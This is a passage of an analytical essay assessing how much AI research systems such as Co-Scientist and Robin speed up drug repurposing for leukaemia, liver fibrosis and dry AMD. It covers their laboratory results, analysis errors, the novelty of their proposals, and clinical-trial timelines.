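Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses of the two drugs in the mixture, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each drug alone that would have the same effect. Suppose viability is halved by 10 nM of drug A alone, 40 nM of drug B alone, or a mixture of 3 nM of A and 12 nM of B. The index is then 3/10 + 12/40 = 0.6, which indicates synergy because it is below 1.

| Combination | MOLM-13 | KG-1a |
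|---|---|---|
| JNJ-64619178 + selinexor | Synergy | Mixed |
| Palbociclib + selinexor | Synergy | Synergy |
| JNJ-64619178 + SNDX-5613 | Synergy | Mixed |
| CB-839 + sulfasalazine | No synergy | No synergy |
| Venetoclax + pinometostat | Mixed | Synergy |
| JNJ-64619178 + selinexor + SNDX-5613 | Synergy | Synergy |
| JQ1 + olaparib + MSA-2 | Synergy | No synergy |

Five of the seven combinations showed clear synergy in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two in both. The researchers think the difference may be due to KG-1a's TP53 mutation, which doctors associate with resistance to chemotherapy.

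The results for the triples probably look somewhat better than they should. The team checked whether each mixture beat the effect expected if the drugs acted independently, and also whether it beat the best single drug, which is much easier. If two drugs inhibit 40% and 30% on their own, the mixture must exceed 58% to pass the first test but only 40% to pass the second. For each pair of doses of the first two drugs, the researchers also displayed the dose of the third that gave the strongest positive interaction. Taking the best of several noisy measurements makes synergy look stronger. Even so, the JQ1 triple mostly showed antagonism in KG-1a, meaning that the drugs weakened each other's effects, so choosing doses this way didn't guarantee synergy.

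Several of the drugs in the combinations are established in AML. Venetoclax is a standard drug for older patients, and US regulators recently approved SNDX-5613 for some genetic types of the disease. The proposals were about what to pair them with. The team tested the combinations on the two leukaemia lines without TK6 as a control, so it isn't clear whether the combinations would harm healthy cells just as much.

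### Liver fibrosis

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue gradually replaces working liver. Google's collaborators at Stanford asked Co-Scientist to suggest new targets among the proteins that switch genes on and off without changing the DNA, and drugs that act on those targets. Experts selected three top-ranked targets. Drugs against two of them significantly reduced signs of scarring in organoids (small lumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory) without poisoning the cells.

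One of the active drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, so this project also produced a candidate for repurposing. Organoids contain several kinds of liver cell and behave more like the organ than a single cell line does. In that respect, the result is stronger evidence than the AML tests, though it comes from only three targets.

FutureHouse also tested vorinostat for dry AMD. The drug changes the activity of a great many genes, so it's fairly easy to make a plausible case for it in almost any disease. Systems that rank written cases may tend to favour drugs like this.

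### Robin's drugs for dry AMD

Robin's first shortlist produced one notable success, Y-27632. *Put the Lab in the Loop* (DeepLearning.AI's summary) reports that Y-27632 nearly doubled the amount of debris retinal cells swallowed, and that a person who analysed the data got the same result.

That shortlist also included MFGE8, a protein that Ghareeb and colleagues used as a positive control, meaning a treatment they expected to work in this test. Including a positive control is good practice, but we can infer little about Robin's judgment from it.

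The second shortlist included ripasudil, which blocks rho kinase just as Y-27632 does, so the two drugs test the same idea. Even if ripasudil is no stronger than Y-27632, the second round was useful because ripasudil is already an approved eye drug.

Ghareeb and colleagues write that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 and take this as a sign that Robin improves its proposals with each round. That is hard to judge because the team used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, and the fivefold higher dose could account for the better result.

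Robin's hit rate is also uncertain. Two drugs were effective over the two rounds, which gives a rate of 13% if the first round covered five candidates, as in the preprint, or 10% if it covered ten, as FutureHouse writes. Whether either figure is good depends on how often an eye specialist's own choices would have worked.

By 2026, the researchers had shifted their emphasis to a third drug, KL001, which they had listed in the 2025 preprint without discussing its result. In their statement for the Nature publication, Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin proposed using KL001 to make the cells swallow more debris by altering their circadian rhythm, or internal daily clock. They don't mention ripasudil. They say the work included validation in primary human retinal cells, which is stronger evidence than the ARPE-19 results, but they give no effect sizes.

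### The 7.5-fold error

Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, at first overestimated ripasudil's effect. In the preprint, it found that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a scientist who analysed the same data found 1.75 times as much.

Ghareeb and colleagues gave the larger figure in the main text, with the smaller one in brackets beside it. Press coverage, including BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness*, then repeated the larger figure. *Put the Lab in the Loop* later gave Robin's figure as 1.89, close to the scientist's, though the summary doesn't explain what changed.

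The preprint doesn't explain the gap either. The scientist's extra correction for background light made very little difference, but other choices can matter a great deal. Suppose treated cells have a brightness of 175 and untreated cells 100, a ratio of 1.75. If an analyst wrongly subtracts 88.5 from each as background, 86.5 and 11.5 remain, and the ratio becomes 7.5. There is no evidence that Finch made this particular mistake, but one wrong setting would be enough to produce an error of this size.

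Finch's analysis and the scientist's both showed that ripasudil helped, so Finch's quick answer was good enough for deciding whether to keep studying the drug. It would have been misleading for choosing between drugs, because Finch's estimate of a 7.5-fold effect makes ripasudil look far better than Y-27632, while the scientist's estimate of 1.75-fold makes the two look about the same. Somebody has to check the fast analysis before the laboratory acts on it, and any calculation of Robin's speed should include the time this takes.

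Finch did better on the RNA data, where a human analysis gave similar results. One gene it picked out was ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats and was three times as active in cells treated with Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues call ABCA1 a possible new target for dry AMD. They say more work is needed to find out whether the changes in gene activity are specific to Y-27632 or accompany any large increase in swallowing.

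Benchmark scores also suggest that Finch needed supervision. ITIF reports that it scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks. The researchers attributed the lower score to the longer chains of reasoning in bioinformatics, where errors build up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete eight steps correctly only 17% of the time. In the dry AMD work, Finch had detailed instructions from experts, which probably helped. The scores are for a system built on early-2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what a data-analysis agent can do in late 2026.

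### How new were the ideas?

A correct proposal saves little time if people already know about it. Y-27632 was closer to existing knowledge than Robin's wide search might suggest. The idea came from a single 2023 article by Si, Zheng and Zhao about how retinal cells swallow and recycle material in AMD. The drug, its effect and the disease all appeared in that article, so Robin didn't have to connect distant fields.

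The step to ripasudil was also short, since it swaps one rho kinase blocker for another that doctors already use in the eye. It may still have been new, because The Scientist notes that eye doctors use these drugs for other purposes and that their role in helping cells swallow debris is less established. A small step can be valuable if nobody has taken it before, especially if it leads to an approved drug.

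KL001 looks more original than ripasudil. Ghareeb and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed the drug or the circadian mechanism for AMD. But KL001 is further from clinical use because it has no safety record in people.

Robin's lists for other diseases contain several familiar answers. Its top choice for NASH, a fatty liver disease, was resmetirom, which US regulators approved for that disease in 2024. Its second choice for Friedreich's ataxia, a nerve disorder, was omaveloxolone, which US regulators approved for that disorder in 2023. These choices suggest that Robin can rank effective drugs highly, but they would not help a laboratory looking for a new use.

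Robin's lists also contain duplicates. Its top ten for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, includes both SS-31 and elamipretide, which are two names for the same compound. The two names also appear side by side in its list for Friedreich's ataxia. A pharmacologist would notice this quickly, but a laboratory that ordered the whole list without checking would test the same compound twice.

Co-Scientist's AML ideas were also mostly modest steps. Gottweis and colleagues describe binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin as candidates with existing evidence. Co-Scientist rated its KIRA6 proposal as moderately novel because the choice of drug was new, but other scientists had already studied IRE1α, the protein that KIRA6 blocks, in AML. For liver fibrosis, laboratories had already tested other drugs that work the same way as vorinostat.

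Co-Scientist did well to give KIRA6 a moderate rating rather than a high one. Its judgment of novelty depends heavily on search. When the team asked it to rate the novelty of ideas from papers that were already public, it gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool, which is much too high, and 2.38 with one.

### What did experts think of the proposals?

Laboratory tests covered only a few proposals, so Google's team also asked experts to judge a larger number. Experts compared answers to 11 research goals without knowing which AI system had produced each answer. They gave Co-Scientist an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Both scores were higher than those of the other three models, two versions of Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1.

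Their overall preference for Co-Scientist was very slight. Its average rank among the four systems was 2.36, with 1 the best, while four equally good systems would each average about 2.5. If one expert had placed Co-Scientist two positions lower on one goal, its average would have been about 2.55. Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are necessary to draw reliable conclusions.

In a separate evaluation focused on drug repurposing, nine cancer and blood specialists from one hospital read 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals, written in the style of an American grant application. Thirteen of the proposals were for AML. The specialists judged each proposal on 15 criteria, such as whether it addressed a real medical need and avoided factual errors. Most of their answers were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the two groups of raters gave broadly similar scores.

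These good marks are partly due to an oncologist who removed proposals that seemed implausible before the specialists saw them. The oncologist rejected pamidronate, for example, which is associated with better outcomes in patients whose cancer has spread to the bone, because it mainly prevents fractures and pain and doesn't attack the cancer. Co-Scientist had apparently treated this association as an effect on the tumour. The paper doesn't report how many proposals the oncologist removed, so a laboratory can't judge from the ratings how good an unfiltered list would be.

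The team also compared Co-Scientist's scores with the Cancer Dependency Map, the public data on which genes cancer cells need. Co-Scientist gave its top score of 5 to only 202 of 40,696 pairs of drugs and cancers, and these tended to involve genes that the cancer cells needed more. This is useful evidence that it had sensible reasons for being selective. But some of those genes are essential to healthy cells too, and the team didn't exclude them. A drug that would harm almost any cell can therefore get a high score, so it's important to test drugs on control cells such as TK6.

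### Hit rates without a comparison

Across both AML searches, four of the eight single drugs reduced the viability of AML cells. This 50% hit rate is very uncertain because it comes from so few drugs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%.

The success rate reflects the oncologists' judgment as well as Co-Scientist's, because they chose the drugs from a longer list. Testing a few of the drugs they rejected would have helped to show how much the hours of expert review improved that rate.

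Neither the AML tests nor Robin's included a shortlist that specialists had drawn up in the usual way, so nobody can tell whether the systems chose better drugs than people would have or just chose similar drugs sooner. Screens of large, unselected chemical collections, which often have hit rates of around 1% or lower, are too easy a comparison. The AML candidates were mostly drugs with known effects on cancer or cell growth, and an oncologist choosing among such drugs would also do much better than 1%.

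Whether the answers were good also depends on how a hit is defined. KIRA6 counts as a success because of its result in KG-1a, but a laboratory that required a drug to work in all four AML lines would have rejected it. The same laboratory would have rejected binimetinib because of its result in NOMO-1. Robin's 1.75-fold increase counts as a success only if it is large enough to help an eye, which nobody knows yet. Nature Asia reports that both teams say their candidates still need preclinical and clinical validation.

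The developers and their partners produced these results, so a repeat by an unconnected laboratory would be more useful than another hit from the same teams. It would be especially useful for KIRA6, whose result depends on a single cell line, KG-1a, and for ripasudil, whose result depends on a disputed measurement.

To compare Co-Scientist's shortlist directly with the specialists', researchers would have to test many more drugs. If Co-Scientist's true hit rate were 50% and the specialists' were 25%, they would need about 58 drugs from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight doses per drug and three wells per dose, the 116 drugs would need 2,784 wells. Filling those by hand would be tedious, but an automated laboratory could fit them on two 1,536-well plates, with room for controls.

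## How much sooner could a treatment arrive?

Co-Scientist and Robin read quickly, which could bring a new treatment forward by a few months in a process that usually takes many years. They could save far more time if they helped researchers avoid failed trials or try a drug that nobody else would have thought of, but no results from patients yet show that they do.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job can save only the time that part used to take. If a share p of the old time becomes s times faster, then:

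speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time taken by the work that is no faster than before, and p/s is the time the faster work now takes, both as fractions of the original total time.

Suppose a newcomer to dry AMD needs 13.5 weeks to read the papers, as FutureHouse's 540-hour estimate implies. Suppose also that the laboratory work takes 12 weeks no matter who chooses the drugs, and that it starts when the reading ends. Reading is then 53% of a 25.5-week project. Robin cuts it to half an hour, so s is 1,080:

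1 / (0.471 + 0.529/1,080) ≈ 2.1

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The last column shows what would happen if the software took no time at all.

| Assumptions | Old time | New time | Speed-up | Speed-up with instant software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer reads for 13.5 weeks, 12 weeks of laboratory work | 25.5 weeks | 12.0 weeks | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Specialist reads for 1 week, 12 weeks of laboratory work | 13 weeks | 12.0 weeks | 1.08 | 1.08 |
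| Newcomer, laboratory work and 5 years of trials | 285.5 weeks | 272.0 weeks | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| As above, but Robin replaces 937 hours of thinking | 295.4 weeks | 272.1 weeks | 1.09 | 1.09 |

A faster model would barely change any of these results, because it could save at most half an hour on reading, or two hours on the whole thinking cycle. Cutting the laboratory work by one week would have a much larger effect, raising the first speed-up from 2.1 to 2.3.

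The speed-up falls from 2.12 to 1.05 when the trials are included, but the time saved is 13.5 weeks in both cases. Three months could matter a great deal to someone losing their sight. The saving would be smaller if the scientists could start growing cells while still reading.

### From a dish of cells to a patient

After a drug works on cells, researchers have to find out whether a tolerable dose delivers enough of it to the right part of the body. They usually test it in animals, both to see whether it helps and to look for harm. Trials in people come next, normally in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

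| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

A drug that enters Phase 1 has roughly a 6% chance of getting through all three phases, which is the product of the three shares. If it does, the company applies for approval and the regulator reviews the evidence.

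The whole process takes longer than the phases themselves, partly because companies need time between trials to study the results, raise money and plan the next one. The median length of clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data. The median in the same series was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), so development slowed while AI tools were spreading.

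One reason was that the gaps between trials grew by three months, as IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports. Robin would save a newcomer almost exactly that much time on reading. If trials took ten years instead of five, the speed-up in the third row of the first table would fall to about 1.03.

### What an approved drug can skip

If an approved drug's new use needs a similar dose, given in the same way, a developer can often rely on the existing safety data and go straight to Phase 2. But the developer must still show that the drug works in the new disease, which is the purpose of Phases 2 and 3. Those are the longest phases and the ones in which most drugs fail.

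Ripasudil's existing use in glaucoma may save less development time than it seems to. Patients take it as eye drops, which act near the front of the eye, while the cells in Robin's test come from the back. If drops can't deliver enough ripasudil to the retina, a developer would have to inject it or design an implant, and then run new safety tests.

Doctors know what dose of binimetinib melanoma patients tolerate. But Co-Scientist proposed combining it with chemotherapy for AML, and the side effects of two treatments can add up, so researchers would have to find a safe dose for the combination. KL001 and KIRA6 are unapproved, so they would have to go through every stage of development.

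In many countries, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it isn't approved for. Some patients could therefore receive a repurposed drug years before a regulator rules on the new use, a shortcut that new drugs lack. But doctors and insurers usually want to see trial results first.

### Trials in dry AMD and leukaemia

Dry AMD trials take a long time because the disease progresses slowly. Suppose the damaged area in an untreated eye grows by 2 square millimetres a year and a drug slows this growth by 31%. After three months, a treated eye would have 0.16 square millimetres less damage than an untreated one, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between patients. After a year, the difference would be 0.62 square millimetres.

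The 31% comes from a Phase 2 trial of OCU410, a gene therapy for geographic atrophy, the advanced form of dry AMD. Retinal Physician's *Phase 2 Data Support OCU410 in GA* describes results after 12 months. Earlier-stage trials can be shorter, and PulseSight, another gene-therapy developer, followed six patients for 16 weeks in Phase 1, according to Retinal Physician's *PulseSight Reports Phase 1 GA Data*.

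Phase 3 trials take even longer. *Trials and Innovations in Geographic Atrophy Therapy* (Harris and Lad, 2025) lists one for elamipretide, which Robin named twice for muscle loss. The trial had finished recruiting by November 2025 but wasn't due to end until August 2027, 21 months later. Together with the 16 weeks and 12 months from the other two trials, that makes about three years of follow-up, not counting recruitment or the gaps between trials. Five years is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption for dry AMD.

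Ripasudil was recently tested in a Phase 3 trial, but for Fuchs dystrophy, a disease of the cornea. CTIS's *A Phase 3 Study to Investigate the Safety and Efficacy of Ripasudil*, a European trial record, shows that the trial ran from August 2023 to October 2025, with 105 planned participants at 16 sites. The main measurement was how soon patients' vision improved in the 12 weeks after surgery, yet the trial lasted more than 26 months. Much of that time was probably spent recruiting patients and setting up sites, which a faster literature search doesn't speed up.

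The Fuchs trial began well before FutureHouse announced Robin's result, so Robin had no part in it. No trial of ripasudil for dry AMD appears to have started by late 2026. About 80 weeks have passed since the announcement in May 2025, which is six times the reading time that Robin saved. Developers may be doing animal or dosing work that they haven't made public.

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three phases of cancer drug trials together average 10.8 years, and that a drug has less than a 5% chance of passing all three. The review doesn't give separate figures for AML. If Co-Scientist saved two weeks of thinking before trials of that length, the speed-up would be a factor of 1.004.

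AML drugs can be developed faster than the average cancer drug, because an untreated patient may have only months to live and doctors can see fairly soon whether a drug is working. SNDX-5613, which Co-Scientist suggested as part of two combinations, won US approval in 2024, about five years after its first trial began, but it was already far along in development when Co-Scientist proposed those combinations. It's unclear whether Co-Scientist's suggestions have led anyone to test its AML candidates further. The disappointing Phase 2 trial of binimetinib, another candidate, took place years before Co-Scientist suggested the drug.

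### Thinking work and laboratory work

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much AI could speed up a whole research project, in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and counted all of them as cognitive except running the experiments. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

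Most of the figures were either below 3 or above 10 for physical tasks, and either below 3 or above 50 for cognitive ones. The researchers took 2 as a realistic gain from the AI of early 2025 for both kinds of task. For a future AI that works almost without supervision, they chose 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones.

Their formula differs from Amdahl's mainly in setting aside time that no technology can shorten, such as the time cells take to grow:

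new time = compressible time / speed-up + fixed time

They applied it to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, where three of the laboratory months are fixed. The table shows how many months the project would take.

| | Laboratory work as before | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as before | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
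| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Robin comes closest to the bottom left cell, where thinking is very fast and people do the laboratory work. The project would take about a third of the original time in that case. In the bottom right cell it takes a tenth, and the three fixed months make up 83% of that.

Even the bottom left cell overstates Robin's advantage, because the 24 months include getting ethics approval, writing the paper and getting it through peer review. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review. Software that cut the six hours to six minutes would hardly shorten the 17 weeks unless it also removed the waiting.

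The team also surveyed eight biomedical researchers about projects they had led. These had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, and 73% of that time was spent on cognitive work. But the researchers said the longest tasks were running experiments, publishing and analysing data, and they put reading and summarising the literature among the shortest. If reading took three of the 72 months, making it instantaneous would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.04.

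Seven of the eight people surveyed thought that a 100-fold gain was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven thought that 25-fold was too high for running experiments. They found large gains more believable for paperwork. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit gains at least moderately. The sample is very small, but the survey asked them to imagine a future in which everyone uses highly autonomous AI linked to robots, so their doubts weren't just about the AI of 2025.

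The reported speed-ups vary a lot even within data analysis. One AI tool cut the time to analyze flow cytometry data, the kind Finch analyzed from the drug screens, from 10–20 minutes to 5, making it two to four times faster. Another took 5 minutes to compare gene activity in RNA samples, while two specialist facilities reported taking 10 to 12 hours. Based on these figures, Finch probably saved far more time on the RNA analysis than on the drug screens.

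The 100-fold estimate for cognitive work is less secure. It is based partly on a FutureHouse result, a 75- to 300-fold speed-up for PaperQA2, the program that Crow and Falcon build on. The team also expected published speed-ups to tend to be optimistic.

None of these estimates includes the trials needed to approve a drug. If five years of trials followed the imaginary project, the most extreme scenario, in which the research is ten times faster, would cut the total from 96 months to 63.6. The patient would get the treatment about 1.5 times faster.

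### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

AI could still shorten the wait if the drugs it finds fail less often. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research, reports that 21 of 24 drugs in that analysis succeeded in Phase 1, and four of ten in Phase 2.

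The Phase 1 rate of 87.5% is well above the historical 40% to 65%. The Phase 2 rate of 40% is about average, but it is based on only ten drugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. AI-discovered drugs could therefore be much better or much worse than others in Phase 2.

The choice of drugs also helps explain the Phase 1 result. BCG's count included repurposed drugs, which ought to do well in a safety trial because people have already taken them. Bender and colleagues, whom the cancer review cites, add that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A drug that is safe for that reason may still not work.

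IQVIA's newer figures show much the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares programmes at small drug companies that used AI with programmes at similar companies that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few programmes had completed Phase 3 to compare. Roland takes the Phase 2 result as good news because it means AI wasn't simply pushing weak drugs through Phase 1 to fail later. This is a fair point, but the group of AI programmes was small.

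Most of those programmes used AI to design new molecules. Fewer used it to choose a disease or a group of patients for a drug, which is closest to what Co-Scientist and Robin did, so the record is only indirect evidence about repurposing.

A more pessimistic paper, published in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery in September 2026, called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). It found that AI had become good at identifying drug candidates, but that these faced the same obstacle in Phase 2 as any other drug. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs come from running Phase 2 and 3 trials, and that AI will probably help mostly with simpler jobs such as statistics and writing documents for regulators.

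Individual drugs have had mixed results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics's AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease, has done better. Insilico says it went from discovery to a candidate ready for safety testing in 18 months, instead of the usual five or six years. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, patients tolerated the drug well and improved more at higher doses, according to *Redefining drug discovery*.

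Rentosertib shows that AI can take years off the early stages of developing a new molecule, but it may not be typical. ITIF cites another BCG study in which only five of 15 AI-assisted drugs reached trials in under four years. AI can save less time in these stages with a repurposed drug, because the molecule already exists.

By October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach Phase 3, so much better evidence should arrive over the next few years.

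### Where larger gains could come from

Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job stays the same. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger jobs. The same could happen in drug repurposing, where a laboratory that once studied one disease might now look for drugs to treat ten.

Suppose one scientist reads about ten diseases in turn, spending 13.5 weeks on each, and a laboratory starts 12 weeks of tests on each disease as soon as the reading for it is done. The last result arrives after 147 weeks. If Robin did all the reading in five hours and the laboratory could test all ten diseases at once, every result would arrive in just over 12 weeks, which is 12 times as fast. That speedup is much larger than the 2.1 times for a single disease, but it requires enough people and equipment to run ten different assays at once.

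Running more trials is harder, because each one needs its own patients, doctors and money. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. Pearlman draws on the investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of new drugs to make the industry less productive for a while. More candidates could still help patients if they let companies be choosier about which to test.

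Choosing better drugs to test could save more time than any speedup in reading. Suppose a company tests drugs for a disease one after another, and each Phase 2 trial takes two years. At a 33% success rate, it needs about three trials on average to find a drug that passes. At 50% it needs two, which saves roughly two years. Even an improvement from 33% to 36% would save 26 weeks on average, almost twice as much as Robin saves a newcomer on reading. So far, neither BCG's figures nor IQVIA's show that AI improves the odds in Phase 2.

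The gain could be larger for a drug that nobody would otherwise have considered. If Robin proposed a treatment ten years before anyone else would have, patients could get it ten years sooner, even if every trial took as long as usual. The drug would probably fail, since the FDA's figures give a drug that starts Phase 2 about a 9% chance of passing both Phase 2 and Phase 3. But the same odds apply to the 13.5 weeks saved by faster reading, which also help patients only if the drug passes, and ten years is about 38 times as long.

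How much of this applies to ripasudil depends on how soon somebody else would have suggested it for dry AMD. Researchers had already published most of the necessary facts by 2023, so another group might have suggested it within a year or two. Having the idea a year sooner would still save almost four times as much time as Robin saved on reading, provided somebody now runs the trial.
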